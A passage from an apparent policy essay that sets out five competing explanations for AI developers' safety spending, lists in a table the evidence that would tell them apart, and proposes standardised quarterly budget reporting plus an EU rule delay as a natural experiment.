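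Delaney and colleagues left company values out of their analysis because they thought it was unclear how values would affect the choice of research topics, and they expected profit to matter more as the stakes grew. That was a reasonable way to study incentives, but their results can't show how much values matter beyond incentives.

### What would separate these explanations

All five explanations can account for a developer that spends more on safety. They differ in when the spending should rise or fall.

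| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing outside pressure | Spending rises at companies that a new rule covers and stays flat at similar ones it doesn't | Budgets of companies just above and below a law's size threshold |
| Conviction | Spending continues where it brings no legal, hiring or sales benefit | Spending on confidential work that protects only outsiders; changes after founders leave |
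| Recruitment | Spending favors work that candidates can see | Budgets for published and unpublished work; surveys of people who turned down jobs |
| Expected regulation | Spending rises when a strict bill looks likely to pass and falls when it fails | Dated budgets before and after key votes |
| Better products | Spending stops once a safeguard starts driving customers away | Trials of how each safeguard affects sales |

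The budgets would need common definitions. Each quarter, a developer could report the staff time and computing power it spent on each safety property, separately counting work that also improves the product. An auditor could check a sample. Tomei and colleagues have proposed disclosing the figures for computing power.

The EU may have created a natural experiment when it postponed AI rules just before they were due to take effect in August 2026. Companies that sell AI for hiring or credit decisions had been preparing for those rules. If they cut their safety budgets that autumn, they had probably been spending because of the law. If they kept spending as before, they had another reason to, or they didn't expect the delay to last.
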